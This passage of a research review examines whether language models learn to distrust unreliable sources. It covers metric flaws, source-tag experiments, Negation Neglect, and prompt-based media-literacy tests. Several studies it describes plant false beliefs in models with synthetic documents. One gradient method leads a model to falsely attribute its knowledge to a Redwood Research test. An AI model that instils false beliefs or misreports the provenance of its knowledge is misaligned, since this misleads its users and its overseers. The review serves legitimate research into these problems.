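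A direction in a model's activations could also track what sounds true instead of what is true. CounterFact can't separate the two well, because its false versions replace a familiar fact with an unfamiliar one. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) test the difference directly in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They show a model labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, then ask it about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

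Checkpoints of the open model OLMo 3 switched repeatedly between judging by truth and judging by plausibility, with no steady improvement during pretraining. Another test in the same set looked at whether the model copied a pattern instead of doing arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on it fell from 81% to 0% and recovered to 82% within about 40 billion training tokens, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed stable. A truth direction found in one checkpoint may therefore not work the same way in the next, even if the model's general ability hasn't changed.

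### Why comparing one wrong answer at a time misleads

Krestnikov asks whether a model learns to favour correct answers when its training text contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, with no tags or differences in format to distinguish them. The main corpus has 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong worked solution. In one condition the errors are random, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type contain the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

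The usual test compares the correct solution with one incorrect solution and counts how often the model finds the correct one more probable. This count, called pair accuracy, is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose that a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among N possible errors. The correct answer's share against any one of them is

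0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/N) = N/(N + 1).

This share is 50% with one possible error, 67% with two, and 91% with ten. With two or more possible errors, the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model still gives truth and error equal weight overall.

Krestnikov's corrected measure, the aggregate share, adds up all the errors the program could have produced:

P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(errorᵢ)].

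A model that only reproduces the corpus frequencies scores 50%, however many errors are possible. The table compares the measures for models trained from scratch on the main corpus, where a random error has 12 possible forms on average. All figures are percentages averaged over four runs. A model with no preference scores 50, except on pair accuracy and the share against one error, where it can score higher.

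| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: aggregate share | Same mistake throughout: aggregate share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7 | 65.5 | 18.6 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 84.1 | 76.0 | 31.6 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 89.2 | 80.3 | 44.1 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 87.4 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.8 |

The 86-million-parameter model favours correct answers over random errors by 9 points, not the 37 that pair accuracy suggests. At the three smaller sizes, the aggregate share is no higher than chance, even though pair accuracy already looks high.

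Small models also spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training, so their very low shares don't mean that they prefer errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the aggregate share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. Spreading probability this way could also hide a slight preference for correct answers. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to every problem, the aggregate share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million. The size at which the preference appears therefore depends on the corpus.

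An experiment with several false rules shows how much the old measure, pair accuracy, can mislead. Pair accuracy was 47.0% when the errors followed one rule and 79.1% when the program chose at random between two rules for each problem. The aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov first took the rise in pair accuracy as evidence that models favour truth because a mixture of false rules is harder to compress, but withdrew that argument after making the corrected measurement.

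A second attempt to confirm the compression account also failed. It used false rules that required the model to store 1 to 64 constants. With an 86-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share against the single error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the rules got longer, but the aggregate share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%.

The predictability of the errors seems to matter more. In a later experiment, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on errors whose size depended on a visible digit in the problem, a pattern the models could partly learn. The aggregate share for correct answers was 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the errors were random. Against the specific error the pattern predicted, the correct answer still had the larger share, about 65% at 474 million parameters. Lower confidence in the correct answers could also explain the lower aggregate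 share, since the two corpora contained different problems and the experiment did not save the probabilities needed to check.

### A source that is wrong in a consistent way

Consistent errors are harder for a model to tell from the truth than random ones, because a source that always makes the same mistake, or keeps to one false story, is as regular as the truth. In the main corpus, models showed no preference for correct answers over an error that followed one rule. Some shares of correct answers preferred were slightly below 50%, mainly because the wrong solutions were shorter on average, and text with fewer tokens tends to get a higher probability. When both solutions had the same length, the largest model preferred the correct one in 49.3% of problems. In the later experiment, models with up to 3.08 billion parameters also stayed within a percentage point of 50%.

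The same happened with altered Wikipedia paragraphs in which, for instance, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of real and altered text preferred the real version of a new paragraph only 46–49% of the time. Each paragraph here has only one altered version, so the problem with pair accuracy doesn't arise.

Consistency did not protect an error in one case. In the experiment on the length of false rules, the shortest rule was also a single consistent mistake, yet the correct answer held 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no measurement that explains the difference.

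When an error is consistent, frequency largely determines which answer the model prefers, as in the earlier example of a 70% false majority. Even with a 60% false majority, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 86 million parameters, frequency mattered less when the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer kept an aggregate share of 36%, compared with the 20% its frequency would predict.

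Scattered errors have a further disadvantage when a model must give a single answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 evenly among ten errors. Greedy decoding then produces the correct answer, although an error is more likely overall. If the false sources all agree, their answer gets the full 0.6 and greedy decoding produces it instead. This probably contributes to the gap in Krestnikov's test of written answers, where models with 86 million parameters solved 53% of problems after training on random errors but only 36% after training on consistent ones. Pair accuracy is useful here because it measures how answers rank.

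Source tags could help with consistent errors by linking claims that other documents can check to claims they can't. The tag zpwlqe does this for Ilke Barrowfen in the corpus of fictional jobs. Krestnikov's mathematics problems lack this link because nothing before the solution shows which kind of source it came from. A model may learn both the right and wrong ways to expand a(b + c), but it can't connect the wrong one to a source whose other mistakes have been exposed.

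The same kind of generalization can spread an error. In the arithmetic experiment, Agent G was truthful on every operator it had used, but the models still predicted that it would be wrong on the fourth because a similar agent was wrong there. If several sources are right about most subjects but share one false belief, a model that relies on their record may accept that belief too. Only evidence about the belief itself, or about things that depend on it, could expose the mistake.

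Krestnikov tested evidence of this sort in one condition, which added verification steps linking problems from different areas of mathematics. The added steps raised pair accuracy against consistent errors from 47% to 71% at 3.5 million parameters, and from 51% to 61% at 86 million. Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in this condition, so part of the improvement may come from the flaw in pair accuracy.

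A better test would combine these verification steps with source tags. The researchers would tag correct solutions with one random string and solutions containing the consistent mistake with another, and would include verification for only some types of problem. They would then ask untagged questions about the other types and compare the model's aggregate share with that of a model trained on the same text without tags. A higher share in the model trained with tags would show that it had used them to apply evidence from problems with verification to problems without it.

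## What changes between toy corpora and the web

Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they "only study IML [implicit meta-learning] using toy datasets". They call reproducing the effect with the data used to train real language models an important next step. They expect the effect to become more prevalent as models and datasets grow, although they tested models only up to 7 billion parameters.

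Pretraining on the web differs from their experiment in at least six ways, and the differences don't all push in the same direction.

| Condition | Tag experiment | Web pretraining | Likely influence on the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source tags | One fixed string per source | Often missing or ambiguous | Weaker |
| Corroboration | Five training questions for every stage 1 alias | Plentiful for famous facts, scarce for rare ones | Strongest for rare facts from well-checked sources |
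| Repetition | 10 to 20 passes over the same documents | Few passes over most documents | Unclear |
| Batch size | 256 short documents | Often millions of tokens | Weaker, unless the learning rate also rises |
| Errors | Drawn at random | Often copied from site to site | May favour the wrong source |
| Reliability | The same on every subject | Varies by topic | Weaker, or misplaced |

### Tags and corroboration

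Most pretraining text arrives without its web address, so a model has to infer the source from the writing. It will sometimes get this wrong, which makes a source's record harder to learn. Suppose that 95% of kvrmto's definitions are correct and 5% of zpwlqe's are, and that a model confuses the two sources 20% of the time. Of the definitions it takes for kvrmto's, only

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%

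are correct. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test inferred sources, but they did vary how well the tag predicts correctness, and the gap between the tags shrank as the tag became less informative. They also found that the definitions can be ordinary prose. The effect persisted when a definition read "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", although the random tag still came first.

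A model can learn how reliable a source is only if other documents check some of its claims, so it has little basis for judging a site that nobody else discusses. But if many documents cover a fact, the model can learn it from them and gains little by trusting any one source. In the small network trained on numbers, the gap between the tags disappeared once there were enough questions about each alias. The effect should therefore matter most for a rare fact on a site whose other claims are widely checked, the situation stage 2 imitates. The language-model experiments used a fixed number of questions per alias, so they don't show how much checking a source needs.

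### Repetition and batch size

Repetition gives a model more chances to learn what a tag indicates, but it also lets the model memorize answers without using the definitions. The image classifier showed the effect even though its training didn't repeat identical inputs, so exact repetition isn't necessary. No experiment with language models has varied the number of passes over the data and measured how the gap between the tags changes.

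Slocum and colleagues measured how repetition affects belief in a single claim, without comparing sources. They kept the number of training steps fixed while reducing the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible false claims, a small set of documents repeated many times instilled belief about as well as a large set. For one highly implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they used 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

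In the batch-size sweep, implicit meta-learning almost disappeared at the largest size, which was at most about a million tokens. Pretraining batches are often larger. But pretraining on the web also takes a great many updates, whereas the model in the sweep made only about one per pass through its data at that size. Developers also tend to raise the learning rate with the batch size, which would offset some of the decline in the effect if the theory of Smith and colleagues applies. The sweep therefore doesn't show what happens at web scale.

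### Copied errors and uneven expertise

Each wrong definition in stage 1 names a random person, so the errors don't support one another. On the web, sites copy mistakes, and each copy looks like independent evidence. Suppose ten untagged documents mention Dunstan Pryle's job. Three are independent reports that he is a glazier, and seven are copies of one mistaken report that he is a surgeon, so 70% of them support zpwlqe's claim. If the same pattern holds for other people, a model minimizes its loss by giving zpwlqe a weight of 0.7, even though kvrmto is always right.

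Copying could thus lead a model to prefer the wrong source as strongly as it would otherwise prefer the right one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could mislead models through "consistent-seeming support". The tag experiments did not include copied errors. Krestnikov's models, trained without tags, showed no general preference for the truth over an error that always took the same form.

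Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, which were either paraphrases of one text or a more varied collection. Variety made little difference when the models were asked directly about the claim, but it mattered much more on indirect tests, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget from the supposed temperature of its ovens. This is some evidence that lightly reworded copies can be enough to make a model repeat a claim, at least when no document in the fine-tuning data contradicts it.

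A different problem arises when a source's reliability varies by topic. Suppose a news site is right in 95% of its sports claims and 55% of its medical claims, and 90% of the claims that other documents check are about sport. Its overall reliability is then 91%. On medical questions with two possible answers, a model that trusts the site at 91% has an average loss of 1.14, compared with 0.69 at the correct rate of 55%. Training therefore rewards the model for learning a separate rate for each topic, but only a tenth of the evidence is about medicine. Joshi and colleagues' experiments with arithmetic operators come closest to testing this, and their models sometimes extended an agent's record to an operator where it didn't apply.

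### Documents edited to look more credible

The most direct test of credibility with realistic documents is still the one by Slocum and colleagues. They asked Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, to edit the cited sources or the technical language in finished documents while changing as little else as possible. It made almost no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Only replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief, mainly on a test that presents the claim in highly technical terms. The researchers caution that this edit changed more of the text and often made it generic, so they can't tell which change was responsible.

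Other features of the documents mattered much more. In a separate experiment, the researchers began with documents that contradicted one another, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief rose substantially when they made the documents consistent or had them state the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect. The claim's plausibility also mattered. Across 24 false claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief after training.

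These results don't refute implicit meta-learning, because the experiment had no equivalent of stage 1. Any advantage for famous institutions would have had to come from pretraining, so the experiment tests whether pretraining on the web has already produced the effect.

Even as a test of pretraining, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and was high by 10,000 for the more plausible claims. If documents without credible names were only half as effective, 40,000 of them would have the same effect as 20,000 with credible names, which would still be enough for strong belief. A comparison using a few thousand documents would be more sensitive.

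The edits also left out sources with a bad reputation, such as hoax sites. The unfamiliar tag's high score is weak evidence that pretraining mainly teaches models to discount bad sources, but comparing famous institutions with unknown ones would not show whether it does.

### Explicit warnings that a document is false

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger cue than an author's reputation. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated documents that present each claim as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document to say that the story was fabricated. The table gives the share of answers from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that reflect belief in the claim.

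| Documents | Belief in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.5% |
| Training documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Training documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Training documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims tested) | 0% and 7% |
| Documents with warnings, supplied in the prompt | 15.3% |

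The model mostly treated the claims as false when the documents and their warnings were in its prompt. After training on the same documents, it treated the claims as true almost as firmly as it would have without the warnings. Putting a warning before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help. The model mostly learned the denial only when the denial was part of the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

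In a small experiment that fits this pattern, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage 1 and fine-tuned a model only on new definitions, using "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model learned the "is" definitions better when tested on names, but not when tested on attributes such as a person's country. Knowing what a label means evidently has only a limited effect on what a model learns from the labeled statement.

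One possible remedy, suggested by the tag experiment, is to show the model during training that the warnings are reliable. In an online discussion of the findings, one of the *Negation Neglect* researchers proposes something similar, on the grounds that models may have seen too few annotated documents to learn how to update on them. Pretraining could include many claims with warnings, along with other documents that treat those claims as false, which would amount to stage 1 with an English warning as the tag. The team tried a small version and reports mixed or negative results, which is some evidence that the effect doesn't extend easily to realistic text.

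A reader in the same discussion doubts that the failure occurs in pretraining, because otherwise models would not know that Harry Potter is fictional. One of the researchers answers that many documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't have to rely on a label attached to the story. The researcher also recalls an unpublished test in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. The model's belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. A model trained on the web may likewise reject many falsehoods because other documents contradict them, without learning to discount the sites that publish them.

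### Changing the gradient instead of the text

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) reproduced the failure with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and proposed a workaround. After training on documents that opened and closed with notes calling them fictional, the model treated the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time.

Penman's remedy, called Goggles, is a set of small networks that modify the gradient during fine-tuning. The model's original parameters stay fixed, and training adjusts only a LoRA, a small set of added parameters. At each token, Goggles take in the LoRA's input, its output and the gradient that reaches it, then add a correction to the update. The finished model runs without them.

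Penman trains Goggles in two loops to learn which corrections to make. The inner loop fine-tunes a LoRA on some documents while the current Goggles modify the gradient. The outer loop adjusts the Goggles to bring the resulting model's answers closer to those of a teacher, the original model prompted to treat the content as fictional. This is meta-learning by design, as in MAML. Training one set of Goggles took about 190 GPU-hours.

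Penman trained a second set of Goggles to make the model attribute false content to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The table shows the percentage of answers that coherently treated the claims as false. The documents used with Goggles had no annotations.

| Subject of the documents | Ordinary training, no notes | Ordinary training, notes calling them fictional | "Fictional" Goggles | "Redwood" Goggles |
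| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ed Sheeran's gold medal | 22 | 22 | 94 | 99 |
| An invented dentist in Portland | 30 | 0 | 76 | 90 |
| 24 invented novelists | 1 | 1 | 89 | 93 |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7 | 12 | 94 | 98 |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 91%, close to the average over both sets of Goggles. The "fictional" set alone averages 88%. Scores on two standard benchmarks of knowledge and truthfulness changed by less than the margin of error, so the improvement doesn't seem to have damaged the model's general ability.

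A simpler method did at least as well as goggles on the dentist and about as well on Ed Sheeran. It trains the model on the documents and the teacher's answers at the same time, but needs new questions and answers for every subject. Goggles don't, because they also work on subjects they weren't trained on. But Penman has tested them only with LoRAs on a single 8-billion-parameter model. Goggles also stop working if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train them, and each new label or model setup needs its own goggles.

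Penman decides which documents to pass through the goggles. The goggles don't detect whether a document is true, and nothing in the method would prevent them from making a model treat an accurate document as fiction. The results show that a model can learn a document's content and status together when something steers the gradient, which ordinary training on the annotated documents did not achieve.

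The "Redwood" results also complicate the use of a model's own reports about its sources, because training had given the model a false account of where its information came from. When the model rejected claims about the dentist, it cited Redwood Research 79% of the time, but the documents came from Mayne and colleagues and had no note about Redwood.

### Judging sources in a prompt

Large commercial models are easier to test with sources in the prompt, because outside researchers can't repeat their pretraining. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) checks whether models apply basic media literacy to such sources. GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the styles of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times to 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document carries a web address or other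 source label, and the prompt tells the model to disregard untrustworthy sources.

In the simplest task, the only relevant document is untrustworthy, such as a piece of fan fiction that mentions an invented agency's budget, and the correct response is to decline to answer. Every model answered anyway more than 35% of the time, and most nearly always did. The models included GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, which newer models have since replaced.

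Models did much better when a trustworthy document contradicted the untrustworthy one, and all of them could correctly say which sources were better when asked separately. They therefore seem to recognize differences in quality but often fail to reject an untrustworthy source when there is no better one to follow. Models that reason at length before answering did best. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

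Performance fell on 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Ahdritz and Kleiman inserted conflicting details, such as the colour of someone's shirt, and asked about them. They suggest the task was harder because the articles in a pair have similar styles. If so, the models' success on the invented documents may depend on both a source's name and its writing style.

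In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) test whether models notice that a source's numbers are impossible. The model reads a workplace conversation in which four sources disagree, then gives its own estimate. In one case, an analyst reports a company's customer retention rate from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. At a retention rate of 75%, a valid interval would be about 3.5 points wide.

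The researchers measure the analyst's influence as

(ŷ − c)/(a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others that take a side. If the others average 82%, the analyst claims 49% and the model answers 55%, the influence is 27/33, or 0.82.

When the prompt contained only the analyst's message and asked for a review of its statistics, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the conversation, they gave it much the same weight as a valid one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the influence averaged over the three subject areas was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Some models noted in their reasoning that the interval looked suspicious but relied on the analyst anyway.

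The averages make this failure look more uniform than it is, because models couldn't detect every flaw even in isolation. In the marketing example, the six models noticed between 0% and 23% of the time that a p-value was lower than the stated method could produce. If a model can't find a flaw when asked to look for it, its trust in the source doesn't show that it detected the flaw and ignored it.

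Prompts that asked for checks also worked better for some models than the paper's phrase "blanket skepticism" implies. Telling Opus 4.5 to verify each source's numbers reduced the influence of impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.43, but that of valid ones only from 0.68 to 0.63. A checklist of the exact errors lowered these figures further, to 0.28 and 0.50. The instructions made Opus somewhat too suspicious of valid statistics, but it still distinguished them from impossible ones. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little or no such improvement.

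### What post-training can hide

These prompt-based tests alone can't show what pretraining taught a model about sources, because released models have also been through post-training, which usually includes examples of good answers and rewards for preferred ones. Post-training might teach a model to use whatever documents a user supplies, even if pretraining had taught it to doubt them. It could also have the opposite effect and teach a model to name respectable sources when asked.

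*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* demonstrates the first possibility in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a small transformer on 800 artificial questions with four possible answers, some accompanied by a hint from one of two sources. The transformer learned to follow the informative source and, in the basic version of the experiment, to ignore the other, whose hints carried no information. After the researchers rewarded it equally for following either source, it moved substantially towards the uninformative source's suggestions but still responded more strongly to the informative source.

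To see how this can happen, suppose training gives a reward R for choosing the suggested answer and applies a penalty of strength β for departing from the earlier model. Let p be the probability that the earlier model gave the suggested answer when it saw the same hint. The optimum under this objective adds R/β to the log-odds of that answer, ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the earlier model had learned to ignore a worthless hint and gave the suggested answer a 25% probability, an R/β of 1 raises that to 48%.

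The same paper divides a finished model's response to a hint into three parts:

A + B − C.

A is the response before reward training, B is the change that reward training makes to answers with the hint, and C is the change it makes to answers without one. Only A shows what the model had learned earlier. A test of the finished model measures the total, so separating the parts requires checkpoints from before and after post-training. The researchers didn't have these for the Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models they tested.

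Pradhan and Goley report that the post-training procedures they examined reinforced the models' reliance on methodological language without teaching them to check the numbers. The word "reinforced" suggests that some of this reliance was already present, but not how much came from pretraining.

Even a model without post-training may treat a source in its prompt differently from the same source in its training data. In *Negation Neglect*, a model mostly rejected the annotated claims when they were in its prompt but believed them after training on them. How well a model judges sources in a prompt therefore doesn't show whether it learned less from bad sources during training.

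### Retracted papers and open corpora

Retracted scientific papers offer a natural test, because publishers often leave the text online with a notice at the top. In rough early checks, Mayne and colleagues found cases in which a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but stated that the paper had been retracted when asked about the study. This resembles what happened with the annotated documents, but the training data may also include articles about the paper and copies from before the retraction. Those copies alone could explain why the model repeats the conclusion.

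One of the researchers suggests looking for clearer examples in the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. Researchers could count the documents that support a claim, identify the sites they come from and check how many carry a warning. They could then compare claims that have equal support but come from sites with different records of accuracy. The sites would still differ in other ways, because an accurate site may also be more clearly written or cover subjects the model has already learned well.

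Random assignment would remove that problem. Researchers could write short documents about invented facts and assign them at random to real web domains with good or poor records of accuracy. They would add these documents to a large sample of ordinary web text, put each document's domain before it, and pretrain a model on the mixture. They would then ask the model about the invented facts with no domain in the prompt. Since chance would decide which domain each fact came from, better recall of the facts from accurate domains would mean the domain names had affected what the model learned. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of fame or subject matter, the researchers would need to match the domains on how often they appear and what they cover.
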